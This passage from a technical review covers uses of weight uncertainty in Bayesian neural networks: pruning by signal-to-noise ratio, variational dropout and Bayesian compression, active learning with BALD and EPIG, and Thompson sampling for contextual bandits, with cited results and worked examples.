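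None of the tests, in the main experiments or the appendix, includes a comparison with pruning by magnitude, |μ|. Random pruning is an easy baseline to beat, and |μ| might have beaten it by as much or more. The quadratic estimate is also a reason to doubt the variance rule. A weight with μ = 5 and σ = 0.5 has a ratio of 10, so removing it would raise the loss by about 50 nats. Removing a weight with μ = 0.001 and σ = 0.01 would barely change the loss. Ranking by variance would remove the first weight and keep the second.

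Differences in scale are also a problem, as with the rescaled ReLU unit. Multiplying one row of the first thin matrix by 10 and dividing the matching column of the second by 10 leaves their product unchanged, but when the data outweigh the prior, it moves the weights in that row earlier in the pruning order.

One feature of IVON does favour ranking by variance. In the commonsense experiments, the starting curvature estimate still had a coefficient of about 37% in the running average after 5,000 training steps. Because this estimate was the same for every weight, it made the σ values more alike, which reduced their influence on |μ|/σ but didn't change the order of the variances. Comparing all three rules on the same trained adapters, without retraining, would show whether σ improves on |μ| in the setting where the theory most favours it.

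## Learning which weights to remove during training

Pruning by signal-to-noise ratio begins after training has produced μ and σ. Variational dropout makes removal part of training, by using a prior under which a weight fixed at zero adds nothing to the KL term. It is based on Gaussian dropout, which multiplies each weight by random noise with mean 1 and variance α. A weight with mean μ then has a standard deviation of √α × |μ|, so

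α = σ²/μ² = 1/SNR²

Ordinary dropout with a drop probability of p produces noise of the same variance when α = p/(1 − p). An α of 1 corresponds to p = 0.5, and an α of 19 to p = 0.95.

Kingma and colleagues introduced variational dropout in 2015 but kept α at or below 1, because training became difficult with more noise. In *Variational Dropout Sparsifies Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Molchanov, Ashukha and Vetrov removed this limit and learned a separate α for every weight. After training, they set a weight to zero if its ln α was above 3, which corresponds to an α above about 20 and a signal-to-noise ratio below 0.22.

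### How the prior drives weights to zero

Variational dropout uses a log-uniform prior, whose density is proportional to 1/|w|. A size between 0.001 and 0.01 is as likely under this prior as one between 1 and 10, so it favours no particular scale. The KL term then depends on α alone. It has no simple formula, but Molchanov and colleagues found an approximation that is accurate to within 0.009:

KL ≈ 0.636 × [1 − S(1.873 + 1.487 ln α)] + ½ ln(1 + 1/α)

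Here S(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The log-uniform prior determines the KL term only up to a constant, which is chosen so that the term falls toward zero as α grows.

| α | Signal-to-noise ratio | KL term (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 2.94 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.03 |

Holding a weight at zero with μ = 0 and σ = 0.01 adds 4.1 nats to the KL term under an N(0, 1) prior, but nothing under the log-uniform prior. A useless weight can therefore shrink to a spike at zero under the log-uniform prior, whereas under the Gaussian prior it returns to the prior's width and keeps adding noise.

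A single weight with a quadratic loss shows when this happens. If the loss has curvature λ and its minimum is at w*, the best mean for a given α is w*/(1 + α). At α = 20, μ is about 0.05w* and σ about 0.21w*. At α = 10,000, σ is only 0.01w*, so both shrink towards zero as α grows. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani derived the exact gradient of the KL term in *Variational Bayesian dropout* (2018). Combined with the formula for the best mean, this gradient shows that α grows without limit whenever λw*² is below 1, which is when removing the weight raises the loss by less than half a nat. For a single weight, training therefore applies the same threshold at which pruning starts to help a sampled network.

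Sampling weights as w = μ(1 + √α ε) makes the gradients noisy when α is large. The gradient for μ then contains the factor 1 + √α ε, which has an average of 1 but a standard deviation of 10 when α = 100. Molchanov and colleagues trained σ directly and sampled w = μ + σε, which makes the factor always 1. Bayes by Backprop uses the same sampling formula, so their method is Bayes by Backprop with a different prior, plus local reparameterisation. On a network with two layers of 1,000 units, training σ directly led to much faster convergence and removed more weights.

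### Results on small networks

On MNIST, Molchanov and colleagues compared their method with magnitude pruning and with dynamic network surgery, a form of magnitude pruning that lets removed weights return:

| Network | Method | Test error | Reduction in weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | None | 1.64% | 1× |
| Fully connected | Magnitude pruning | 1.59% | 12× |
| Fully connected | Dynamic network surgery | 1.99% | 56× |
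| Fully connected | Variational dropout | 1.92% | 68× |
| Convolutional | None | 0.80% | 1× |
| Convolutional | Magnitude pruning | 0.77% | 12× |
| Convolutional | Dynamic network surgery | 0.91% | 111× |
| Convolutional | Variational dropout | 0.75% | 280× |

A larger VGG-style network kept its 7.3% error on CIFAR-10 with 48 times fewer weights. Training had to start from an ordinary trained network, because a random start led to over-pruning, in which many weights were removed before they could become useful. Another remedy is to leave out the KL term at first and then phase it in.

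Molchanov and colleagues also trained networks on images with random labels, which ordinary networks can memorise even with dropout. Variational dropout removed every weight, and the resulting network gave the same prediction for every image. They suggest that the method penalises memorisation, but call for a more thorough investigation. When they started from a network that had already memorised the labels, training with variational dropout could preserve the memorisation, but the objective was worse than for a network with no weights left.

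### Removing units and choosing bit widths

Removing scattered weights saves less memory and computation than one might expect from the counts above, because the program has to store the positions of the remaining weights and most hardware can't skip the zeros efficiently. In *Bayesian Compression for Deep Learning*, Louizos, Ullrich and Welling (2017) removed whole units instead, which leaves smaller but ordinary weight matrices.

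One approach starts from a family of priors in which each weight is Gaussian with mean zero and a random standard deviation z. Different distributions for z give different sparsity-inducing priors. If z can only be either zero or a fixed positive value, the prior is spike-and-slab, which requires a lot of computation because M weights have 2ᴹ possible patterns of zeros. A log-uniform z gives the prior used in variational dropout, and a half-Cauchy z gives the horseshoe. The log-uniform prior either removes a weight or leaves it almost unpenalised, while the horseshoe also allows moderate shrinkage.

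To remove units, Louizos and colleagues used one z for all the weights leaving an input or hidden unit, and one for all the weights of a convolutional filter. They learned a mean and variance for each z and deleted the whole group when its z became too noisy. With the log-uniform version, a network with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 300 and 100 units shrank to 278 inputs and hidden layers of 98 and 13 units. In a VGG network, most of the layers with 512 filters kept between 10 and 30 of them.

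They also used the variances to decide how precisely to store the remaining weights. Suppose a weight has μ = 0.4273 and σ = 0.05, and the computer can store only multiples of 1/16, or 0.0625. Rounding μ to the nearest multiple, 0.4375, gives an error of 0.0102, about a fifth of σ. In the quadratic approximation, an error e raises the loss by e²/(2σ²), which here is 0.02 nats. The average increase over all possible rounding errors on this grid is 0.07 nats, compared with the half a nat that sampling the weight adds. Covering the range from −1 to 1 in steps of 1/16 takes 32 values, so each weight needs 5 bits instead of the usual 32.

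If σ were 0.0005, the same rounding error would raise the loss by about 208 nats. A grid with steps of 1/2048, about as fine as this σ, needs 12 bits. Each halving of σ requires one more bit.

Louizos and colleagues set the precision once for each layer, from the average variance of its weights, and used a floating-point format with one sign bit and three exponent bits. An average can hide large differences. If half the weights have σ = 0.1 and the other half σ = 0.001, the square root of the average variance is 0.07, which is far too coarse for the second half. In practice the loss of accuracy was small:

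| VGG on CIFAR-10, log-uniform version | Test error | Compression |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 8.4% | 1× |
| Units removed | 8.6% | 14× |
| Units removed and fewer bits per weight | 8.8% | 56× |

The bit widths also depend on the upper limits set for σ before training, which were 0.1 in the first layers of this network and 0.2 in the next few.

They caution that mean-field inference can underestimate the variances and therefore assign more bits than necessary. But the smaller mean-field values are appropriate when the program rounds each weight separately. In the earlier example of two weights on equal inputs, the mean-field σ is 0.1 and the exact marginal σ is 0.71. Rounding both weights to steps of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.08 nats on average, while steps of 0.71 raise it by about 4, because separate rounding errors change the sum of the weights, which the data determine precisely.

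### The objection to the log-uniform prior

The log-uniform prior is improper, meaning its total probability is infinite. The area under 1/|w| is 6.9 between 0.001 and 1 and 13.8 between 0.000001 and 1, and it keeps growing as the lower limit approaches zero. Some improper priors still give a valid posterior, but Hron and colleagues proved that this one does not if the likelihood is continuous and non-zero when some weight equals zero, as in standard networks. The posterior then has infinite mass around zero, so there is no exact posterior for q to approximate. *Variational Gaussian Dropout is not Bayesian* (2017) contains an earlier version of the argument.

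Restricting the prior to a wide but finite range makes it proper, but the posterior then depends on the range. Hron and colleagues considered a one-weight classifier that has seen a single example. By their formula, if |w| is between e⁻⁵ and e⁵, the posterior mean is 14.7. Widening the range to e⁻¹⁰ to e¹⁰ raises the mean to 1,101. As the range keeps widening, the mean can approach zero, any positive number or infinity, depending on how the two limits change.

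They conclude that variational dropout is better understood as maximum likelihood with a penalty. The penalty rises steadily with μ²/σ², which may explain why the method works. On this reading, researchers can give the KL term any weight. But σ no longer represents posterior uncertainty, and the argument from message length also fails because an improper prior cannot define a code.

One reply was to change the prior. *Variational Bayesian Dropout with a Hierarchical Prior* (2018) accepts the objection, substitutes a proper two-level prior and reports better compression. *Bayesian Sparsification Methods for Deep Complex-valued Networks* (2020) describes another variant from 2018, in which each weight has a Gaussian prior with its own learned variance. The best prior variance for a weight is μ² + σ², and substituting this into the Gaussian KL formula gives

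KL = ½ ln(1 + 1/α)

This is the last term of the approximation by Molchanov and colleagues. It equals 2.31, 0.35 and 0.02 nats at the three values of α in the table above, close to the log-uniform figures. Sparsity therefore doesn't depend on an improper prior. But this prior is fitted to the data separately for each weight, which Molchanov and colleagues had avoided because it can overfit. The horseshoe prior is proper without such fitting. In the experiments of Louizos and colleagues, it compressed VGG slightly more than the log-uniform prior did, with slightly higher error.

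### A comparison on large networks

The high compression rates from 2017 did not carry over reliably to other networks. In *Learning Sparse Networks Using Targeted Dropout* (2019), a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with variational dropout was 90.2% accurate with 70% of its weights removed, 83.4% with 80% removed and 15.2% with 90% removed. Targeted dropout, which applies dropout mainly to weights that pruning is likely to remove, kept accuracy at 92.5% with 90% of the weights removed.

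Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019), in *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, ran the most thorough comparison of variational dropout, magnitude pruning and L0 regularisation, with over 4,000 experiments. L0 regularisation multiplies each weight by a random gate and penalises the expected number of nonzero gates. The researchers tested the methods on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and a Transformer trained to translate English into German. For each network, every method had the same number of training steps and no limit on tuning.

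On the Transformer, L0 regularisation and variational dropout did best at low to moderate sparsity, but magnitude pruning beat variational dropout once 80% or more of the weights had been removed. Training with magnitude pruning was 1.24 times faster than with L0 regularisation and 1.65 times faster than with variational dropout.

On ResNet-50, L0 regularisation failed. In hundreds of runs, it either removed nothing or reduced the network to guessing. Variational dropout matched or beat magnitude pruning at first. However, magnitude pruning had removed the same share of every layer, which at 98% sparsity left the first layer with 188 weights. Variational dropout had learned to spare the first and last layers. Gale and colleagues then left the first layer intact, pruned the last by only 80% and trained for 1.5 times as long. With these changes, magnitude pruning was better at all but the highest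 sparsity levels. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), a survey, puts the crossover at about 95% and adds the figure for 90% sparsity:

| Weights removed from ResNet-50 | Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary training | 76.7% |
| 80% | Tuned magnitude pruning | 76.5% |
| 90% | Tuned magnitude pruning | 75.2% |
| More than 96% | Variational dropout | Over 70% |

Much of the benefit of learning α therefore came from choosing how many weights to remove from each layer, which a simple rule could largely reproduce. Consistent with this, Kuhn and colleagues later found that shuffling which weights were removed within each layer barely affected convolutional networks.

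Variational dropout also needed more than twice the memory on ResNet-50. On 32 accelerator chips, training took 9.75 hours, compared with 3.15 hours for magnitude pruning. The result was sensitive to the starting σ. A value of about 0.00055 worked, but at 0.0067 the network could not match ordinary accuracy, and at 0.000045 it was accurate but training removed no weights. Gale and colleagues acknowledge that other settings or architectures could change the ranking.

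### Keeping the network sparse throughout

Variational dropout trains a μ and σ for every weight, including those it later removes. Li, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Training Bayesian Neural Networks with Sparse Subspace Variational Inference*, avoid this by choosing the number of active weights in advance and fixing all the others at zero. They start from a random selection and alternate between two stages:

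1. Train μ and σ for the active weights by the usual variational method.
2. Remove the active weights with the lowest scores, and activate the same number of others whose gradients are largest.

A newly active weight needs a positive σ, because with local reparameterisation the gradient for σ is zero when σ is zero. The program gives the weight the average σ of the active weights in its layer.

The prior can be an ordinary Gaussian because it no longer has to create the sparsity. Fixing the number of weights also sets the final size directly. With a sparsity-inducing prior, the size depends on the penalty and the threshold, so reaching a target can take many attempts. Chen and Garner note the same drawback in adapter methods that rely on penalties.

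The results for ResNet-18 were:

| Dataset | Weights removed | Accuracy | ECE | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 95.1% | 0.004 | 1× |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 94.6% | 0.005 | 0.10× |
| CIFAR-10 | 95% | 93.7% | 0.006 | 0.05× |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 78.2% | 0.0016 | 1× |
| CIFAR-100 | 90% | 75.8% | 0.0017 | 0.10× |
| CIFAR-100 | 95% | 73.8% | 0.0018 | 0.05× |

In the same study, variational dropout reached 90.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 77% of the weights removed and used about 12 times as many arithmetic operations as the 95% sparse network. Training time falls as much as the operation count only if the hardware can skip zeros. Raising the starting σ from about 0.001 to 0.01 immediately hurt the dense network but did not hurt a network with a tenth of the weights, perhaps because fewer random weights add less noise.

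Li and colleagues tried several scores for choosing which weights to remove, including |μ|, |μ|/σ, and the mean of |w| divided by the standard deviation of |w|. They reported the best accuracy with the last. But this score ranks single weights in exactly the same order as |μ|/σ, so any difference in accuracy between the two must come from chance or numerical rounding. If the last score beat |μ| by a similar margin, that would be weak evidence that σ helps.

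### Learning a prior for every weight

*Shaving Weights with Occam's Razor* (Dhahri, Immer and colleagues, 2024) tests more clearly whether a variance improves on magnitude. The method trains one value per weight and uses the Laplace approximation to estimate P(D), the probability of the data averaged over the prior. During training, it adjusts a separate prior variance for each weight to increase this estimate. If the curvature matrix is diagonal, the best prior variance is again μ² + σ², where σ² now comes from the Laplace approximation. Weights that are not needed to fit the data therefore get narrow priors and shrink.

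Their pruning score, the squared weight multiplied by its posterior precision, is the square of the signal-to-noise ratio. They compared it with magnitude on ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, with no retraining after pruning:

| Weights removed | Ordinary training, magnitude | Ordinary training, precision score | Learned priors, magnitude | Learned priors, precision score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 88.2% | 88.1% | 91.6% | 90.8% |
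| 90% | 61.6% | 64.1% | 89.2% | 90.7% |
| 95% | 32.9% | 37.5% | 81.8% | 90.0% |
| 99% | 16.1% | 17.3% | 41.8% | 66.3% |

Learning the priors improved accuracy more than changing the pruning score did. At 90% sparsity, learned priors raised accuracy under magnitude pruning by 28 points, and changing the score added only 1.5. At 95%, however, pruning by the precision score gave accuracy 8 points higher than pruning by magnitude on the same networks. Retraining narrowed the gap between the methods. This may be why in 2026 Kuhn and colleagues, who retrained after every round, saw little difference between |μ|/σ and |μ|.

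The variances in this test come from the curvature at the trained weights, so the advantage does not require learning σ by sampling as in Bayes by Backprop. Dhahri and colleagues note that their training takes more computation than ordinary training and that the curvature calculations can become unstable with low-precision weights. A version that removes whole units reduced computation and memory by a factor of 10 to 20 with little loss of accuracy.

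## Choosing which data to label or which action to try

Inputs are often much easier to get than labels. A hospital may hold thousands of unlabelled scans but have only a few hours of a radiologist's time. Active learning tries to make good use of that time by choosing which scans to label. A program trains a network on a few labelled examples, scores the unlabelled inputs, sends the highest-scoring ones to a person for labelling, and trains again.

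A network with a learned σ for every weight can supply the scores. The program samples complete networks from q and measures how much their predictions for the same input disagree, rather than reading the σ values one by one as pruning does. In a linear model with independent weights, a weight with a large σ causes disagreement only when its input is large. The weights on a pixel that is black in every training image keep the prior's σ, but they don't affect the score of an image in which that pixel is black.

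### Scoring an input by disagreement

The best-known score is BALD, short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement, which Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues introduced in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011). It uses entropy, written H, which measures how uncertain a distribution is. Entropy is the average of −log probability. With base-2 logarithms its unit is the bit, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit.

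The aim is to find the label that would reduce uncertainty about the weights the most. *Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreements* (2021) writes this as choosing the input x with the largest expected fall in entropy:

H[w|D] − E_y[H[w|D,x,y]]

Here y is the unknown label, and the average is over the labels that the current model expects. Computing this directly would take a new posterior for every candidate input and every possible label. Bayes' rule offers a way round, because it gives

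P(w|D,x,y) / P(w|D) = P(y|x,w) / P(y|x,D)

Take the logarithm of both sides and average over w and y. The left side becomes the expected fall in entropy above, and the right side becomes

BALD(x) = H[P(y|x,D)] − E_w[H[P(y|x,w)]]

The first term is the entropy of the average prediction, and the second is the average entropy of the separate networks' predictions. Both require only the class probabilities from a few sampled networks. Those networks are drawn from q instead of the exact posterior, so any error in q affects the score.

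Suppose we sample two networks and each gives a probability that the answer is "yes":

| Probabilities | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | BALD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |

We get the same numbers by working from the weights. The two networks start out equally probable, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty about which is right. In the first case, a "yes" label raises the probability of the first network to 0.9, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, a fall of 0.53. In the second case, neither label changes the odds between the networks.

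A score based only on the entropy of the average prediction would be the same for both inputs. But the second might be a photograph so blurred that people would label it either way, and getting a label for it would teach the network nothing.

Houlsby and colleagues tested BALD with Gaussian processes, models whose posteriors are much easier to approximate well. BALD clearly beat random choice, and on average it needed fewer labels than every other method tested to reach the same accuracy. With neural networks, its performance also depends on how well q approximates the posterior.

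### Labels saved in language and image tasks

Siddhant and Lipton (2018), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Natural Language Processing*, were the first, as far as they knew, to use Bayes by Backprop for active learning with deep networks. They compared it with Monte Carlo dropout, an ordinary network's confidence, and random choice. They used two datasets for each of three tasks: classifying sentences, finding names in text, and labelling who did what to whom. Each run began with a random 2% of the training data and added 2% per round until it reached 50%, with the network retrained from scratch each time. They averaged the results over three runs.

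All the active methods beat random choice. On the name-finding task, active learning reached 98–99% of the full-data score with 20% of the labels, while random choice needed 50%. Active learning saved fewer labels in sentence classification. Bayes by Backprop and dropout performed about equally well, and both consistently beat choosing by plain confidence, though in a few cases only marginally. The 20% and 50% figures compare active learning with random choice, so they do not show how many labels were saved by having a distribution over the weights.

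Siddhant and Lipton call their score BALD, but they used the share of sampled networks that disagree with the most common answer. This can differ a lot from BALD's entropy formula. With two classes, if one network gives the first class a probability of 0.51 and another gives it 0.49, their votes split evenly, the greatest possible disagreement between two networks, but the entropy formula gives only 0.0003 bits. They also made only the word-level layers random in the name-finding networks.

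Siddhant and Lipton point out that consistency matters more here than in ordinary training. Someone with a fixed labelling budget can't try several methods and keep the best, because the first attempt uses up the budget. Siddhant and Lipton therefore chose their settings using only the initial 2% of labels.

*Efficacy of Bayesian Neural Networks in Active Learning* (Rakesh and Jain, 2021) compared ensembles of five networks with dropout and with variational networks that used the grouped log-uniform prior of Louizos and colleagues. It scored unlabelled examples by vote share and by the entropy of the average prediction. On CIFAR-10 with a VGG network, the ranking of the methods depended on how the networks were retrained after each round. When training continued from the previous round's weights, accuracy reached about 75% for the variational network, 67% for dropout and 55% for the ensemble.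 When each round started from scratch, there was no clear difference between the three.

They suggest that the ensemble overfitted because it had no regularisation. If so, the 20-point gap is weak evidence about which method chose better images, since the variational network would also have learned more from the same ones. Separating the two effects would require training identical networks on the images that each method selected. The variational network still had the practical advantage of being smaller, with twice the parameters of an ordinary network compared with five times for the ensemble. It was poorly calibrated, but rescaling its probabilities after training largely corrected this without changing its accuracy.

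### Fine-tuned language models

Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, extended these comparisons to large pretrained models. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, a model with 8 billion weights that takes images and text, to match the graph of a function to one of four formulas. Training began with 10 labelled graphs. In each round, the program scored 1,000 randomly chosen candidates, added the 10 with the highest scores to the training set, and trained new adapters from scratch. They averaged the results over four random seeds.

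All the Bayesian methods except Laplace had a lower log loss than ordinary fine-tuning. BLoB, the adapter version of Bayes by Backprop, did about as well as dropout. Three other methods stood out:

- ScalaBL learns one variance for each of the adapter's 8 ranks, whereas BLoB learns 8 for every input dimension.
- Training-Free Bayesianization takes an ordinary trained adapter and adds noise, whose overall level it sets with a single number found by search.
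- A deep ensemble trains ten separate adapters and learns no variances.

The better results therefore did not come from giving every weight a separate σ. Samplawski and colleagues suspect that ScalaBL did well because having so few random dimensions usefully constrains the model when there is little data.

They describe no comparison with random choice, so the experiment cannot show how many labels any of the methods saved. The Bayesian methods also used BALD while ordinary fine-tuning used entropy, and a lower log loss could come from better calibration on equally good data. This is plausible because in another of their experiments, on commonsense questions with no active learning, the Bayesian methods gave better uncertainty estimates when the training set was small, and the advantage disappeared as the training set grew towards 10,000 questions.

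*Enhancing BERT Fine-Tuning for Sentiment Analysis in Lower-Resourced Languages* (2025) applies BALD to smaller language models and reports better performance and lower data requirements. The models were fine-tuned as epistemic neural networks, which take an extra random input and produce different predictions for different values of it. The disagreement between predictions comes from that input, again without a σ for each weight.

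### Too little uncertainty between clusters

Active learning with a mean-field q can also do worse than random choice, because the predictions can be too certain in gaps between clusters of data. Foong, Li and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this error in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, using noisy points from a sine wave in two clusters with a wide gap between them. Under Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the uncertainty was small at the clusters and grew in the gap, as it should, but under mean-field inference it was about as small in the gap as at the data.

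A sum of three ReLU units shows why independent weights have this difficulty:

f(x) = w₁ReLU(x + 1) + w₂ReLU(x) + w₃ReLU(x − 1)

If w₁ = w, w₂ = −2w and w₃ = w, this function is a bump of height w at x = 0, and it is exactly zero below −1 and above 1. Let w have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The bump may then point up or down by an unknown amount, but the predictions outside it are certain. Now keep each weight's standard deviation the same and make the weights independent:

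| x | Variance, linked weights | Variance, independent weights |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 (in the gap) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 0 | 26 |

With independent weights, σ values large enough to make the network uncertain in the gap also make it uncertain at 1 and 2, where there is data. Training has to shrink the σ values to fit those points, which also reduces the uncertainty in the gap.

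Standard benchmarks don't reveal this problem because they hold out test points at random, so few fall in a gap in the training data. Mean-field inference was one of the two best methods on such tests. Foong and colleagues then sorted each dataset by one input and held out the middle third for testing. On two of the datasets, mean-field inference did about as badly as a network with fixed weights, whose average log-likelihood was dozens or hundreds of nats lower than a linearised Laplace approximation's.

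*On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) proves that the error is unavoidable in some networks. The result applies to a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and any mean-field Gaussian over its weights. If two inputs lie on opposite sides of the origin, on a line through it, then at any point between them that is closer to the origin than both, the variance of the output is at most the sum of the variances at the two inputs. For example, if the variance is 0.01 at each of two clusters, it cannot exceed 0.02 at such a point, however far apart the clusters are. Because this limit holds for every mean-field Gaussian, a better optimiser or a different prior would not help.

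With two or more hidden layers, this limit no longer applies and a suitable mean-field q exists, but training did not find it. In the gap between clusters of data, the trained networks' standard deviations were often ten times too small, and adding layers did not correct this. When Foong and colleagues started training from a q that already had the right uncertainty in the gap, optimising the variational objective removed that uncertainty. Farquhar and colleagues were more optimistic in *Liberty or Depth*. In their regression test, deeper mean-field networks showed more uncertainty in the gap, though not necessarily as much as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

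To see what this does to active learning, Foong and colleagues used Naval, a dataset of 11,934 measurements from ship propulsion systems. They started with five random points and added 50 more, one at a time, always taking the point with the largest predictive variance. For comparison, they used a Gaussian process equivalent to an infinitely wide network, for which exact inference is possible. The table gives test errors averaged over 20 runs, on a scale where always predicting the mean scores about 1:

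| Hidden layers | Mean-field, chosen points | Mean-field, random points | Exact, chosen points | Exact, random points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

With exact inference, choosing which points to label, instead of taking them at random, cut the error to about a third. With mean-field inference and one hidden layer, it raised the error sixfold, leaving the network hardly better than guessing. The data form clusters at different distances from the origin, and the mean-field network kept choosing points from the outer clusters and none from those nearest the origin, where it was overconfident. Choosing points did less harm in networks with more layers, but the best mean-field result in the table still comes from the one-layer network trained on random points.

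Foong and colleagues chose Naval because they had already seen active learning fail on it, so it is not a typical case. Most of its variation lies along a single direction, which puts many points between others. Text and images have far more dimensions, which may partly explain why Siddhant and Lipton found no such failures.

### Informative labels that do not help

BALD can waste labels even when q is exact, because it treats information about any weight as equally valuable. For a linear model with Gaussian noise of variance s², an input's score is ½ log₂(1 + v/s²), where v is the variance of the sampled networks' predictions for that input. Suppose a model has two independent weights, each with variance 1, the noise variance is also 1, and we will only use the model on the input (1, 0). That input scores 0.5 bits, while (0, 3) scores 1.66 bits. BALD therefore chooses to label (0, 3), which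 gives information only about the second weight, although that weight has no effect on the predictions we will use.

Similarly, an unlabelled digit image may have a smudge in a corner that is black in all the others. The weights on those pixels still have the prior's σ, so the sampled networks will disagree about the image, and its label will mostly provide information about pixels that are almost always black.

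*Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) makes this criticism in general terms. BALD mainly selects inputs far from the data already seen, without accounting for which inputs the model will be used on. The paper proposes measuring how much information a label would give about predictions instead of weights, an idea it traces to MacKay in 1992. The score, called expected predictive information gain (EPIG), is the mutual information between the new label and the label of a test input, averaged over test inputs. In the two-weight example, EPIG is 0.21 bits for (1, 0) and zero for (0, 3), so the order reverses.

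Bickford Smith and colleagues found in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) that EPIG led to better predictions than BALD across a range of datasets and models. EPIG requires a sample of the inputs the model will be used on. Like BALD, it relies on networks sampled from q, so it does not correct a q that is too certain in the gaps between training data.

### Trying actions by Thompson sampling

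Disagreement can be used in a similar way when a program has to learn while it acts. In a contextual bandit problem, an agent sees some information, called the context, chooses one of several actions and receives a reward. It never learns what rewards the other actions would have given. If it always takes the action with the highest predicted reward, it may never discover that another one is better.

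Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, handles this by acting on one random draw at a time. Blundell and colleagues adapted it to Bayes by Backprop:

1. Draw a set of weights from q.
2. Observe the context and predict the reward of each action with those weights.
3. Take the action with the highest predicted reward.
4. Train μ and ρ on the result, and repeat.

Suppose the sampled predictions for action A have mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, and those for B have mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.5. If the two vary independently, B has the higher sampled prediction in about 35% of draws, so the agent chooses it fairly often. Once experience has reduced B's standard deviation to 0.05, with the same mean, the agent chooses B only 4% of the time. Thompson sampling tries an action only if it might be the best one, whereas BALD would seek out informative inputs regardless of their reward.

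Blundell and colleagues tested this on a public dataset of mushrooms. The agent was given a mushroom's features and chose whether to eat it. Eating an edible mushroom earned 5. Eating a poisonous one earned either −35 or 5 with equal probability, an average of −15, and leaving a mushroom alone earned 0. The experiment measured regret, the total reward lost compared with an agent that eats every edible mushroom and no poisonous ones. Each prediction averaged two weight draws, which makes the agent explore somewhat less than a single draw would.

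Blundell and colleagues compared the Bayes by Backprop agent with agents that used an ordinary network and acted at random 0%, 1% or 5% of the time. The agent that never acted at random ate nothing for about the first 1,000 mushrooms and then suddenly began to eat. The 5% agent explored too much. If half the mushrooms are poisonous, its random actions add about 0.25 to its regret per mushroom for as long as it runs. The Bayes by Backprop agent tried both actions from the start and soon made almost no mistakes, so its regret nearly stopped growing. These results are averages over five runs. Blundell and colleagues knew that variational methods tend to underestimate uncertainty, which could have stopped the exploration too early, but they saw no sign of this.

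### A broader comparison

The result held up on mushrooms but not elsewhere. Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek (2018), in *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown*, compared dozens of method variants on a range of bandit problems, with 50 runs of each. The table gives total regret as a percentage of the regret from choosing at random, using each method's default settings. The mean rank covers the full set of problems, and lower is better throughout:

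| Method | Mean rank | Mushroom | Statlog | Covertype | Financial | Jester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes by Backprop | 39.8 | 3.6 | 12.6 | 58.2 | 22.6 | 71.4 |
| Ordinary network, no deliberate exploration | 28.7 | 6.7 | 2.9 | 27.7 | 12.7 | 69.9 |
| Dropout | 30.5 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 30.7 | 17.6 | 66.2 |
| Bootstrapped networks | 22.4 | 5.6 | 0.7 | 26.2 | 9.2 | 73.4 |
| Neural linear | 22.0 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 29.9 | 11.4 | 75.4 |
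| Linear model, exact posterior | 13.9 | 2.4 | 7.3 | 34.0 | 5.7 | 61.9 |

Bayes by Backprop had about half the regret of the ordinary network on the mushroom task, but more regret on the other four tasks. Tuning its settings on one of the datasets improved its mean rank to 34.4 at best, still worse than that of the untuned ordinary network. Mean-field inference had done well on standard regression tests where good uncertainty estimates improve the score, so doing well on those tests did not guarantee good decisions.

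Errors in q do more harm in bandit problems because the agent's choices determine its data. If q wrongly puts nearly all its probability on weights that predict a low reward for an action, the agent stops trying that action and never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake.

Riquelme and colleagues looked for the cause with a linear model, for which they could compute the best mean-field q exactly. Agents that used this q did well. Bayes by Backprop on the same model improved with more training between decisions but always remained worse. The amount of training made far more difference than replacing the exact posterior with the best mean-field q. Riquelme and colleagues concluded that the main problem was acting on half-trained σ values. Ordinary training can continue until σ settles, but a bandit agent has to act after every few updates, and training to convergence each time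 would take too much computation.

The linear experiments also compared two ways of ignoring correlations between weights. Keeping each weight's conditional variance, as mean-field inference does, understates the uncertainty about each weight but worked better for choosing actions. It had a mean rank of 14.3, close to the exact posterior's 13.9, while keeping the correct marginal variances gave a mean rank of 33.1. In the earlier example of two weights on equal inputs, independent draws with the marginal variances would give their sum a variance of 1, compared with 0.02 under mean-field. An agent using those draws would keep exploring long after it had enough data to estimate the sum accurately.

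The neural linear method in the table avoids half-trained variances. It trains an ordinary network and fits an exact Bayesian linear regression to the outputs of the last hidden layer, so only the final weights have a distribution. Riquelme and colleagues tested it on an artificial problem in which one action always gives a reward of about 1.2, while each of four others gives about 50 when the context falls in a small region and about 1 otherwise. An agent that keeps choosing the safe action never finds the large rewards. Neural linear was probably the best method on this problem, performing nearly ten times better than the ordinary network, dropout or bootstrapped networks.

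## Protecting and combining weights according to their uncertainty

Pruning uses σ to find weights that a network doesn't need. Two other applications treat a small σ as a sign that a weight stores information worth keeping.

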